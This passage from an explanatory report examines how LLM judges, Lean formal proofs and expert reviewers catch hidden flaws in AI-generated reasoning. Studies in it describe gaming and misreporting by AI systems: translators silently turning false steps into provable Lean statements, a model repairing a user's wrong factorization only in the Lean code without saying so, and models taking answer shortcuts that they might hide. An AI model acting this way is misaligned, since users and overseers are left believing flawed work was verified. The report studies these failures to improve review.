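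Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max also tended to give higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting. The correlations were weak, at about 0.16 and 0.17, and GPT-5.2 Pro's scores showed no such tendency.

All seven judges are now old models, but the results still show why matching the experts' average is a poor test of a judge, whatever the model.

### Finding the errors that referees found

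A judge can give a flawed proof the right grade for a bad reason, such as objecting to a valid step. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge's reasons match those of experts. They used referee reports from the second batch of First Proof and kept 16 solutions on which the referees agreed. Three were essentially flawless, and the other 13 contained 24 distinct errors. GPT-5.5 had to quote each passage it objected to and explain what was wrong.

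GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors the referees found (its recall), and 76% of its objections matched one of those errors (its precision). Running the same check several times and pooling the objections hardly raised recall, so it generally missed the same errors each time.

Barkallah and colleagues did better by having the model rewrite the proof first. Their method breaks a proof into blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and checks each block separately. Recall rose to 66% at 77% precision, and further runs raised recall to 71%.

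One of their examples, from an Olympiad solution, shows why this can help. The proof had established that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later step treated this as meaning that all the set's nonzero members have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the original statement but not the stronger one. The substitution is easy to miss in a long proof, but the short block put the original statement next to the argument that misused it.

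With only 24 errors, the difference between 54% and 66% is about three errors. The benchmark leaves out proofs on which the referees disagreed, which were probably harder to judge. GPT-5.5 also merged the referee reports into the list of errors and decided whether each objection matched an error on the list, so the comparison with experts depends in part on the model being tested.

### Students who are right for the wrong reason

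Teachers have long marked the answer and the method separately, because students can reach right answers by bad reasoning. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) tested whether models can detect such cases, using 20,964 human-labeled student responses to 15 mathematics questions.

One question was (−8) − (−5). A student might subtract 5 from 8 and then add a minus sign because the question has negatives in it. This gives −3, which is correct. The same rule gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3.

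Only 343 of the responses (1.6%) combined a right answer with flawed reasoning, and 71% of those 343 came from two questions. In both questions, a common mistake happens to give the right answer for the numbers used. Imran and Bulathwela recommend that question writers check for this and change the numbers if necessary.

Small models trained on the labeled responses recognized at least 98% of the wrong answers but fewer than 58% of the correct answers with flawed reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash, without special training, caught 51 of 61 such cases (84%) and wrongly flagged 6% of the correct answers with sound reasoning. More reasoning time slightly lowered its balanced accuracy.

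Imran and Bulathwela estimate that Gemini would raise about four false alarms for every correct answer with flawed reasoning that it caught. They seem to have applied the 6% false alarm rate to wrong answers too, although an answer key would remove those before Gemini saw them. Out of 1,000 responses, about 600 are correct with sound reasoning and 16 are correct with flawed reasoning. Gemini would flag about 36 of the 600 and 13 or 14 of the 16, which is fewer than three false alarms per real case. Most of its flags would still be wrong because so few correct answers have flawed reasoning.

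They also tested Gemini on model-written solutions to competition problems, taken from the dataset that Lightman and colleagues' labelers had marked step by step. Gemini detected errors in 93.5% of flawed solutions with wrong answers and 83% of those with right answers. As in the physics experiment, it detected errors less often when the answer was right, and with 200 solutions in each group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

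Some explanations don't contain enough information to judge. A student who writes only "I subtracted" may or may not understand negative numbers. *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), a follow-up, gives the model a mark scheme that describes the expected method and lets it answer "needs clarification". Without that third option, a judge has to either report a misconception the student may not have or pass an answer it can't assess. Judges of LLM outputs face the same choice when a solution skips a step.

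### When the experts themselves disagree

An early comparison found only moderate agreement between LLM judges and experts. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists which of two answers to a question in their field was better. The judges agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64% (guessing would give 50%). These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They also measure preferences, so a disagreement doesn't show that the judge missed an error.

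How high such a score can go depends on how much the experts agree with one another. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored model-written research proposals from 1 to 5. At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched a colleague's only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs and the team kept only judgments held with strong confidence.

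The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals that one confident researcher scored at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and every other model was close to chance. The margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, so Fable 5's lead is uncertain.

Two biases explain some of the failures. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Contrary to the rubric, the models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. A result that far below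 chance suggests that it consistently preferred the wrong quality. When the team removed the question from the prompt, the models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs.

Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap with human researchers, partly because Fable 5 did much better when the two proposals came from different questions.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. Both might do better with more effort. Choosing a promising research plan is also a different task from finding a false step, so a model could be poor at one and good at the other.

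### Published rates that depend on a judge

Several published rates of flawed reasoning come from LLM judges. The range of 8.2% to 44.1% for shortcuts in correct answers comes from a detector that Ren and colleagues built. Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check the reasoning in their training experiments, and Wen, Liu and colleagues also relied mainly on a model. The rates of 35.5% for GPT-4V and 50.4% for competition mathematics, however, come from people who read the solutions. The 15.6% rate in physics comes from physicists' labels combined with a debate between two LLMs, with a person settling the disagreements.

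*Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* reports a mismatch between answer and reasoning in 38% of 480 attempts at puzzles that require working out a rule from examples. A judge model scored the reasoning. The 38% also includes wrong answers from a model that seemed to understand the puzzle, so the figure doesn't measure only hidden flaws.

In the physics experiment, the choice of judge could have greatly changed the published rate of flawed reasoning. Experts found flawed reasoning in 24 of the 154 solutions with correct answers, or 15.6%. If a blind judge with the panel's average error rates had supplied the only labels, it would have flagged about 45 of the 130 sound solutions and 12 or 13 of the 24 flawed ones, for a rate of about 37%. Fable 5, also judging blind, would have flagged about five sound solutions and between 7 and 12 flawed ones, for a rate of roughly 8% to 11%.

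A rate from an LLM judge is hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how the judge did on a sample labeled by experts. Ren and colleagues reported this, so readers can see that their rates could be too high or too low.

### The case against LLM judges

Models often check their own work because using the same model twice is convenient. This is useful only if the model applies the same standards when it checks as when it writes, and those standards are right. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models on both points.

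In one test, models had to write a correct answer with a deliberately wrong explanation, then judge what they had written. Average agreement was 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models often failed either to produce the flawed explanation or to recognize the flaw afterward.

Across ten models tested on clinical cases, the more self-consistent models also repeated more of the errors that physicians had confirmed. This correlation doesn't show that consistency causes errors, but it is a good reason not to treat a model's approval of its own answer as independent confirmation.

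Automated judges don't seem to favor models from their own family much. Gonzalez and colleagues found negligible bias towards proofs by such models. In a physics experiment, Yeadon and colleagues found no significant difference in how often judges caught errors by related and unrelated models, but the experiment included so few related pairs that it could have missed a moderate bias.

Another objection is that skill at solving problems doesn't guarantee skill at grading. Barkallah and colleagues cite a study in which Gemini Deep Think, which had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, graded Olympiad proofs with only 50% accuracy. A human gold medalist would surely do better, since people usually learn to solve hard problems and to recognize bad proofs together, which may not be true of models.

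### The case for LLM judges

The strongest argument for LLM judges is that the realistic alternative is often no review at all. Yeadon and colleagues couldn't get physicists to read all of their solutions, but the two models in the debate read every one. Nobody could arrange expert review for the millions of answers that models write every day, so even a judge that finds only half of the hidden flaws would catch many that would otherwise be missed.

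Experts are also an imperfect standard. In the physics audit, the verdicts from the debate between models matched the physicists' judgments about as often as the human annotators in the pilot agreed with one another. The match was slightly less frequent on whether a solution had an error and slightly more frequent on the exact step. The two comparisons used different solutions, but they don't suggest that another physicist would have agreed with the physicists much more often than the models did.

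Models also find errors that experts have missed, as they did in FrontierMath. Barkallah and colleagues studied 100 mathematics papers whose authors had corrected errors that they missed before posting. GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap model, located about 60% of the 109 known errors over eight runs.

This result is impressive, but the model only had to name the right lemma or theorem, not explain what was wrong with it. It also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error. Some may be real errors that the authors never noticed or mentioned, so the model's precision is uncertain. The papers date from 2023 to 2025, and the model may have seen some of the corrected versions in training.

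Automated judges have improved a great deal. In the physics experiment, Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B, both from 2024, had blind scores of 0.540 and 0.595, compared with 0.844 for Fable 5. Not every recent model did well: DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.525, and the newer models that did well are probably also much larger. Still, objections based on judges from two years ago are weak evidence about the best judges today.

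### Where the best models stand

None of the comparisons with experts on physics solutions, university proofs or referee reports included GPT-6 Astra or a later model. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A judge that can solve almost any problem it has to check has an advantage, because it can work out the answer and the intermediate results independently. That should help most when the solution's answer is wrong. If the answer is right but the reasoning is flawed, the judge's own answer will match the solution's, and the judge still has to read the steps.

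Fable 5's blind result in physics is the best available estimate of how much a strong judge could help an expert. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, Fable 5 flagged between 12 and 17, and between 7 and 12 of those contained a real flaw. A physicist who read only the flagged solutions would do about a tenth of the reading but miss at least half of the hidden flaws. That may be acceptable for a set of practice problems but not for a calculation that someone has to sign.

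## Formal proof checking and what it leaves to the expert

The best LLM judge in the physics study missed at least half of the hidden flaws. Lean catches every invalid step in a formal proof, but it can't check an argument written in English. A language model usually translates the argument into Lean's language first, and the translation can omit a flaw that was in the original.

### How Lean checks a proof

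Lean is a programming language in which a user can write a theorem and its proof. While the user works, Lean keeps a list of goals (Wang, Wu and colleagues, *FaithSieve*, 2026). Each goal consists of the available assumptions and a statement that still needs a proof. Commands called tactics close a goal, simplify it or split it into several, and the proof is complete when no goals remain.

Suppose the theorem is that n² + n is even for every whole number n. In Lean, one tactic can split this into a goal for even n and a goal for odd n. If n = 2k, then n² + n = 2(2k² + k), which closes the first goal. If n = 2k + 1, then n² + n = 2(2k² + 3k + 1), which closes the second. An author might prove the even case and write "the odd case is similar", but Lean would report that the odd goal is still open.

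The tactics build a complete proof, and a small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows Lean's rules. A model can guess thousands of times, because the kernel rejects any proof with an invalid step, however the steps were found. A user also has to confirm that the proof adds no new axioms and doesn't contain "sorry", the word Lean accepts as a placeholder for a missing proof. Software can check both, and if the proof passes, the formal theorem is proved.

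A March post on the theory blog Computational Complexity (2026) points out that most papers give only high-level proofs, so a referee has to decide subjectively whether there is enough detail, whereas Lean makes that decision objective.

The drawback of formal proofs is their length. The "de Bruijn factor", explained in a September post on Computational Complexity, is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. A five-page proof that takes 100 pages in Lean has a factor of 20. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 13 million lines, which would take five months to read at one line per second without a break. In practice, nobody will read such a proof to find out whether it follows the human argument.

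### What acceptance does and doesn't establish

A paper with a Lean proof attached raises three separate questions:

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal theorem proved? | Run Lean |
| Does the formal statement mean what the author intended? | Compare the two statements |
| Is the prose argument right? | Check the prose, or check that the formal proof follows it step by step |

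Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *AIPROVER*. Lean can certify that a proof is valid and complete, but someone has to judge whether the theorem and the argument match the original.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how a statement can go wrong with an example from calculus: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded.) Lean accepts three versions of this as well-formed statements:

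- One requires the set to contain at least one point. This is what the author meant.
- Another leaves out that requirement. It is false, because a function on an empty set has no maximum, so any attempt to prove it would fail.
- The last reverses the order of two phrases. It states that for every point y in the set there is a point x where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true, since x can be y itself.

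The last version is the most dangerous because it has a one-line proof and would mislead a reader who knew only that Lean had accepted "the extreme value theorem."

### A wrong factorization that became a correct proof

The prose can be wrong even when the formal statement is perfect. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to turn a faulty argument into Lean. The theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The argument they supplied gives −1 as a double root and 1 as a single root, and concludes that

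p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² ≥ 0.

This factorization is wrong. At x = 0 it gives −1, but p(0) = 1. The inequality doesn't follow from it either, because x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. The correct factorization is

p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1).

The square can't be negative, and x + 1 can't be negative when x ≥ −1, so the theorem is true.

The user asked the model to write up their argument, which had an error in a step the conclusion depended on. The model found the correct roots and returned a valid Lean proof, but it corrected the error only in the Lean version. The user might reasonably have taken Lean's acceptance as confirmation that their original argument was correct.

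In another test, the model replaced a correct argument with a different correct one. The theorem states that if A is a symmetric matrix (a table of numbers whose entry in row i, column j equals the one in row j, column i), the diagonal entries of A² add up to at least zero. The prose proof first changes coordinates so that every entry of A off the diagonal is zero. The Lean proof skips this step and uses the fact that the sum equals the total of the squares of all the entries of A. A mismatch between the two proofs therefore doesn't show that the prose proof is wrong.

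Both results follow from how these systems usually work. The model revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it, and Lean checks only the code, not the prose. If the prose argument is invalid, a faithful translation can't pass, so the model can succeed only by proving the theorem differently.

### Four derivatives or five

OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time comes as a prose paper and Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the two.

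One lemma in the paper concerns the equation Nφ = F, where Nφ is the rate of change of φ in a fixed direction on a two-dimensional torus (a square whose opposite edges join up). To control φ and its first m derivatives, the paper uses the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean theorem uses the first m + 5.

The two proofs add up different series. F is a sum of waves, and controlling m + 4 of its derivatives limits the size of a wave of frequency k to about 1/k^(m+4). Taking m derivatives of φ multiplies this by k^m, and undoing N can multiply it by another k, which leaves 1/k³. In two dimensions there are roughly k waves with frequency near k, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/k², which is finite. The Lean proof uses one more derivative and adds up terms of size 1/k⁴.

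So the paper's reasoning here appears to work, but Lean has checked only a weaker bound. The extra derivative did not matter in the Lean proof because F has derivatives of every order there. But a mathematician who wanted to use the lemma for a function with exactly m + 4 derivatives would have to rely on the paper's prose.

A bound on pressure differs more. In the paper, it depends on the size of the difference between two velocities. In Lean, it also depends on how steeply that difference varies, because the formal proof uses different inequalities.

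Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean code doesn't show the prose proof is correct, and that the prose needs the same refereeing as any other paper. They don't dispute the formally proved theorem or claim that the prose proof is wrong.

They describe the manual comparison as delicate and very time-consuming. GPT-6 Astra described each of the two mismatches in just over three minutes. However, in their prompts they pointed it to the passage and said they suspected a mistranslation, so this doesn't show that it would have found the mismatches by itself.

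### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem". Their argument runs as follows:

1. A textbook picks a polynomial equation and defines n as the smallest whole number for which the equation has no solution in whole numbers. It then defines r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.
2. The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if n does. If every n gives an equation with a solution, the passage is about nothing, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate it.
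3. A translator that always answers correctly must therefore decide, for every such equation, whether n exists. With nine or more unknowns, no program can do this. It would remain impossible even with a device that solved the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop.
4. More elaborate definitions of n make the task harder without limit. In the paper's classification, each problem has a level of difficulty, and a translator that handled all these definitions would have to solve problems beyond every finite level.

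The theorem is correct, but it applies only to a translator that must be right about every possible text and can never answer "I don't know". It doesn't imply that any particular text is hard to translate. Similarly, no program can decide for every other program whether it stops, but anyone can see that a program that only prints one word will stop.

The paper's worked example uses the equation x₁ + x₂ = n, which always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so there is no smallest n without a solution. A careless translation into Lean can still pass, because Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. This makes n equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the algebra. Someone who knows about this default could catch the mistake in a minute.

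The translator could also avoid the decision by including the claim that n exists in the formal statement. If n doesn't exist, the statement is false and can't be proved. Whoever tries to prove it then has to deal with the difficulty, as they should.

The result rules out a program that translates every text and guarantees that each translation is correct. Researchers still have to measure how often translators make mistakes on real papers, because the result doesn't show this.

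### How often translations are unfaithful

How often Lean accepts a proof of the wrong statement depends heavily on the material. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 178 theorems from postgraduate courses and research. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and a set of Lean tools, produced a statement and proof that Lean accepted for 110 of them (61.8%), but only 20 of the statements (11.2% of the 178) matched the intended theorem. On a benchmark of shorter undergraduate statements, the acceptance rate was on average only 2.1 percentage points higher than the match rate.

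Across the output of six system configurations, a vote among three LLM judges accepted only about 9% of the translations that experts considered correct.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAN-GAP*, translated 1,966 exercises from a graduate algebra textbook into Lean. OpenAI's Codex agent produced at least one well-formed Lean statement for 95.5% of them, but an LLM judge rated only 51.2% of its files faithful and another 38.4% partly faithful. The judge's scores are uncertain because the team didn't calibrate them against experts. For the 430 exercises in the published dataset, two people checked every statement, which took more work than any other stage.

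For someone looking for hidden flaws, the rate on false steps matters most. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 valid steps from solutions to mathematics problems and had a model edit each one to make it false. They call it "silent correction" when a translator turns a false step into a true formal statement.

One edited step has the premise 3^x = 5 and a conclusion in which 45 was changed to 51. A translator declared x to be a whole number, but no whole number satisfies the premise. Anything follows from an impossible premise, so Lean accepted the false conclusion. The same translator had correctly let x be any real number in the unedited step.

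All four specialized translators often made silent corrections. Goedel, which did best on true steps, also made the most silent corrections on the three harder datasets. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 made far fewer. The difference probably comes from training on whether Lean accepts the result, which teaches a translator to produce provable statements.

The published rates may already be too high for the best systems. In May 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks, and Lean users soon found serious errors. One user examined a book in which Meta claimed to have translated 56% of the target statements, and couldn't find any accurate translations. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that by September, experts had concluded that Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem worked. But mathematicians had supplied the formal target statements for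 that project, as Jana and colleagues point out, so it is weaker evidence that a model can translate statements unaided.

### Checking a statement clause by clause

Several tools from 2026 break the comparison into smaller parts. Han and colleagues write a set of "shadows" for each theorem, which are simpler statements that together are equivalent to it. For the theorem that every multiple of 6 is even and divisible by 3, one shadow would state that every multiple of 6 is even, and the other that every multiple of 6 is divisible by 3. Lean then checks whether the translation implies each shadow, which exposes missing conclusions. It also checks whether the shadows together imply the translation, which exposes added conclusions.

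This method agreed with experts 98.8% of the time. But someone must already have a correct Lean version of the theorem to write the shadows, so the method is better for testing translators than for checking a new result. The team even found an error in one of its own reference statements and withdrew that problem.

FaithSieve doesn't need a reference. It breaks a prose proof into small steps, because a proof that A implies C doesn't show that an author was right to go from A to B and then from B to C. A model translates suspicious steps, and another check scores how well each translation preserves the premises, the conclusion and the overall meaning:

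faithfulness = √(premises × conclusion) × overall meaning

If a translation keeps the conclusion but loses one of two premises, and scores 0.9 for overall meaning, its faithfulness score is √(0.5 × 1) × 0.9, or about 0.64. The system uses Lean's result only if the translation's faithfulness score is high enough.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the system could identify the first wrong step in each of 350 olympiad-style proofs, or recognize that there was none. It succeeded 81.4% of the time, compared with 72.3% for GPT-5.4 reading the proof directly. When the team relaxed the faithfulness requirement, accuracy fell to 70.9%, so Lean's verdicts helped overall only when something checked the translations first. A model does this checking, and it can also make mistakes.

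Other tools make it easier for a person to judge whether a formal translation matches the original argument. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) translates Euclid's proofs segment by segment, so that a gap in the argument shows up in a particular segment. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows students its translation of each step in plain language, because if it silently repaired a step, they couldn't tell whether it had checked the argument they wrote. Bastounis and colleagues object that translating back into English can also introduce errors, but students know what they meant and can at least notice if the English version states a different claim.

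### How much refereeing remains

Formal proof is meant to remove the need for expertise and persuasion, according to Quanta Magazine. It largely succeeds when the question is whether a theorem is true. In November 2026, mathematicians obtained a formal proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, a result whose human proof had grown to more than 500 pages. The company Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which fills tens of thousands of pages that no single person had fully understood. Anthropic has cut the time needed to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem from 11 days to 30 hours.

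On this view, most refereeing of proofs will soon be unnecessary. Referees spend much of their time on routine steps, which Lean checks better than they do. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), researchers can also use AI-generated proofs of lemmas without worrying about hallucinations.

Formalization can reveal hidden flaws if the system reports its repairs. Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification, all minor and correctable. If it had corrected them silently, the formal proof would have been equally valid, but readers of the papers would not have learned about the errors.

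How much work remains for the expert depends on the definitions the theorem's statement relies on. Fermat's Last Theorem mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a reader can check the formal statement in minutes, even though millions of lines follow it. A theorem about fluids relies on definitions of a solution, a force and a blow-up, and an expert has to check each of them. Anyone who wants to learn from the prose proof or reuse a lemma from it also needs to know that it is correct.

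People also decide what to prove and what to do with the result. Yang (2026), in *Why Correct Answers Are Not Enough*, imagines an AI system that plans public services for several districts. Software has checked a formal proof that no permitted plan costs less than the system's plan, but residents of some districts would have to wait far too long. A referee would find no error in the proof. Experts can turn the complaint about waiting into a new requirement, such as a maximum waiting time, and ask whether any plan meets it. Residents and public officials still have to decide how long a wait is acceptable and how much they will pay to shorten it.

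## How to run a review that finds hidden flaws

Lean can't check most of what language models write, so experts still have to read it. Researchers have tried most parts of a good review separately but not together, and the evidence is much stronger for some parts than for others.

A school physics question is enough to show how each part works. A ball drops from a height of 20 m, gravity accelerates it at 10 m/s², and air resistance is negligible. How long does it take to land? Suppose a model writes:

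1. The ball starts at rest and gains 10 m/s of speed every second.
2. The time to land is the height divided by the acceleration, t = h/g.
3. So t = 20/10 = 2 s.

Two seconds is right, but the formula t = h/g is wrong. A ball falls ½gt² in time t, so t = √(2h/g), which also gives 2 s. The two formulas agree only when h/g is 2. From 45 m the ball takes 3 s to land, but h/g gives 4.5. The units are also wrong, because h/g is in seconds squared, not seconds.

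### Choose reviewers who could solve the task

Reviewers should be able to answer the question unaided, and should do so before reading the model's solution. A reviewer who has just written √(2h/g) will see that step 2 differs from their own work. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, an expert reworked the calculation for every problem before the researchers finalized its reference answer.

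The evidence for this step is indirect. Physicians who answered more of the GPT-4V questions correctly also found more flaws, but only nine physicians took part. When given wrong suggestions, experienced radiologists made fewer mistakes than beginners but were still wrong more than half the time.

The reviewer's expertise should also match the question closely. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* gave each problem to a physicist who worked in its subfield. But Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite a survey in which only 28% of studies that had people judge machine-written text used domain experts at all.

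The reviewer should check the question before blaming the model. For two of their benchmarks, the physicists repaired faulty questions where they could, for example by adding a missing boundary condition. If the ball question hadn't mentioned air resistance, the reviewer should have added it rather than faulting the model for ignoring it.

### Read the reasoning before checking the answer

Reviewers should record a verdict on the reasoning before they see the answer key, because knowing that 2 s is correct makes the formula h/g look more trustworthy than it is. Reviewers who already know the answer from solving the problem can cover the model's final answer and check whether each line follows from the one before.

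The best evidence for having reviewers judge the reasoning before they see the answer comes from an experiment by Yeadon and colleagues, in which LLM judges approved many flawed solutions when told that the answers were correct. Physicists may be harder to sway. The experiment also gives some support for revealing the answer afterwards. Judges that gave a verdict before seeing the answer named the exact first false step in 42% of flawed solutions, compared with 38% for judges that saw the answer from the start.

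However, seeing the answer also made judges withdraw objections. Compared with asking them to reconsider, it raised the share of flags they withdrew by 41 percentage points on sound solutions, which removed false alarms, and by 19 points on solutions with hidden flaws, which discarded correct findings. Reviewers should therefore keep the blind verdict on file and change it only for a reason that concerns a particular step.

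### Mark the first false step

Naming a step turns a general doubt into a claim that another person can check. In the ball solution, step 2 is the first false step. Step 3 is wrong only because it applies the formula from step 2.

Yeadon and colleagues illustrate the rule with a problem in which a body falls from height R. The solution wrongly uses 2R from step 2 onwards and makes a separate mistake in step 7. The reviewer marks step 2, the earlier error, even though the mistake in step 7 determines the final number. Yeadon and colleagues chose this rule because they considered judgments about which error caused the result less reliable.

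Even with the rule, annotators in their pilot often chose different steps, so the mark is more useful for showing the next reader where to look than as a measurement. Training probably helps. The lead author prepared nine worked examples and a video for the annotators, who then disagreed most about passages where the model was exploring an approach. Before it starts, a team should agree on how to treat missing steps and passages like these.

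### Ask whether the answer depends on the error

One way to test whether the answer depends on a false step is to cross out the step and see whether the rest still establishes the answer. Without t = h/g, nothing in the ball solution leads to 2 s, so the answer depends on the error. Another solution might correctly use t = √(2h/g) and then say that the ball lands at 10 m/s. The correct landing speed is 20 m/s, but the argument for 2 s still holds without that remark.

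This question can change the result of a review more than any other, since most of the hidden flaws in the physics audit proved harmless. It is also harder to answer than whether a statement is true, and Yeadon and colleagues didn't measure how often two people would agree on the answer. Reviewers should write down the reason for their judgment. They should also note false remarks that could mislead someone even if the answer doesn't depend on them, such as a wrong landing speed that an engineer might need.

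### Change the numbers or the case

The reviewer can expose the error in seconds by putting 45 m into the model's formula, without running the model again. Asking the model the new question doesn't test its first solution, which would still be wrong even if the model used the correct formula this time.

The new numbers have to make the wrong formula, h/g, give a clearly different answer from the correct one. Halving both the height and the acceleration doesn't work, because both formulas still give 2 s. A height of 19 m is also a poor choice, because h/g gives 1.9 s and the correct formula gives 1.95 s, a difference that rounding could hide. Yeadon and colleagues didn't accept answers that matched the key only because of excessive rounding.

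Checking the units requires no new numbers, but it can't detect a missing numerical factor. For example, the formula √(h/g) has the right units but gives the wrong time, 1.4 s.

The student answers that Imran and Bulathwela studied are good evidence that a bad method can go unnoticed when the numbers happen to give the right answer. There is less evidence about how many flaws reviewers find by changing the numbers in a model's solution. In medicine, the reviewer can change a finding that the explanation relies on, as in the experiment with the blank heart tracing.

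A better question can also make the answer key more useful. If the question had asked for the time in terms of h and g, h/g would not have matched the key. Ren and colleagues found that shortcut rates ranged from 16% on PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark, to 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They suggest that whole numbers and names may be easier to guess and check than formulas, but they didn't test this explanation.

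### Have the model apply the concept

To check whether the model uses the right formula for falling objects, the reviewer could ask a follow-up question, such as how far the ball has fallen after 1 s. The correct answer is 5 m, but a model that still uses t = h/g will answer 10 m. Asking for the landing speed would not reveal the error, because both formulas give a fall time of 2 s, which multiplied by 10 m/s² gives 20 m/s.

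Mancoridis and colleagues' results support this step, but only for older models. A wrong follow-up answer doesn't show that the original solution was flawed. The test is most useful to people who plan to use the model for more work of the same kind, and others can skip it.

### Check the sources

The reviewer should check that each source the model cites exists, contains the claim attributed to it, and applies to the case at hand. If the model cites a textbook for t = h/g, the reviewer should open the book. It will probably give h = ½gt² instead, perhaps with a note that the equation holds only when air resistance is negligible, which would matter if the question were about a feather.

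The invented theorem in First Proof and the dermatologists misled by citations are good evidence that this step is needed.

A checklist may help reviewers search more thoroughly, as it seemed to in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study. Their checklist has seven categories of error and covers fabricated citations, invented technical terms and failures to combine several papers correctly. The team also sorted the scientists' 188 questions into 11 types and matched kinds of error to each, so a reviewer could use a shorter checklist for each type.

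### Use two reviewers and an adjudicator

Two reviewers should read the solution separately, and a third person, the adjudicator, should settle any disagreement. If one reviewer marks step 2 of the ball solution and the other marks step 3, where the wrong units first appear in a calculation, the adjudicator would choose step 2 because the formula was already wrong there. In the physics audit, the adjudicator didn't know whether a proposed label came from a physicist or from the models' debate, and so couldn't automatically defer to either.

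A second reader often changes the outcome of a review, as the First Proof referees' disagreements about errors showed. Adjudicating a disagreement produces one label but doesn't guarantee that it is right, so the team should keep the original verdicts and report how often they differed.

### Score correctness apart from presentation

The ball solution deserves full marks for its final answer, high marks for clarity and none for its reasoning. Averaging the three scores would make the solution look fairly good. Separate scores, which First Proof adopted for its third batch, keep the high mark for clarity from masking the false formula.

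Giving each criterion its own box on the form won't entirely solve the problem, because tired evaluators still confuse criteria. Some criteria, such as coherence in the physics pilot, carry almost no information, so a team can drop them and spend the time checking the reasoning.

### Let the model decline to answer

A model that can't derive the landing time should have a way to decline. Otherwise it has to guess, and a guess of h/g matches the answer key and gets full marks. Ren and colleagues gave models a fixed phrase for declining because they worried that banning shortcuts without offering an alternative would make models more likely to hide them.

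The benefit depends on how strict the instructions are. The strictest version mostly removed answers that relied on shortcuts, but in physics it also reduced the share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts from 26.7% to 20.9%. A milder version told models how their work would be graded and still allowed legitimate searches. It raised that share from 52.4% to 64.3% in competition chemistry, though on a sample of only 42. Reviewers should count refusals separately from wrong answers so they don't mistake caution for error.

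### How many outputs to read

A small review can easily miss rare flaws. If a share p of outputs are flawed, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one flaw, this has to be 5% or less:

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), rounded up

At the physics audit's rate of 15.6% for any error, n is 18. At its rate of 1.3% for load-bearing errors, n is 229. These numbers assume that reviewers catch every flaw they meet. If they catch only a share r, the formula needs rp in place of p:

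| Share of flaws that reviewers catch | Outputs needed if 15.6% are flawed | Outputs needed if 1.3% are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18 | 229 |
| Half | 37 | 460 |
| A third | 57 | 690 |

For rare flaws, n is roughly 3/(rp), so halving the share that reviewers catch doubles the reading.

Both rates are for solutions with correct answers, which made up 65% of the solutions in the physics audit. A team starting with ungraded outputs of similar difficulty would need about 350 to get 229 correct ones. The outputs should also answer different questions, because several solutions to one question may share the same mistake.

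When there are plenty of outputs, two reviewers need fewer readings to find a first flaw if they read different outputs. Two people who each catch half the flaws, independently of each other, together catch 75% when they read the same outputs. At the 1.3% rate, this lowers the requirement from 460 outputs to 306, but reading 306 outputs twice takes 612 readings. Double reading is still useful for part of the sample, because it shows how often reviewers disagree.

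### Utah's staged review

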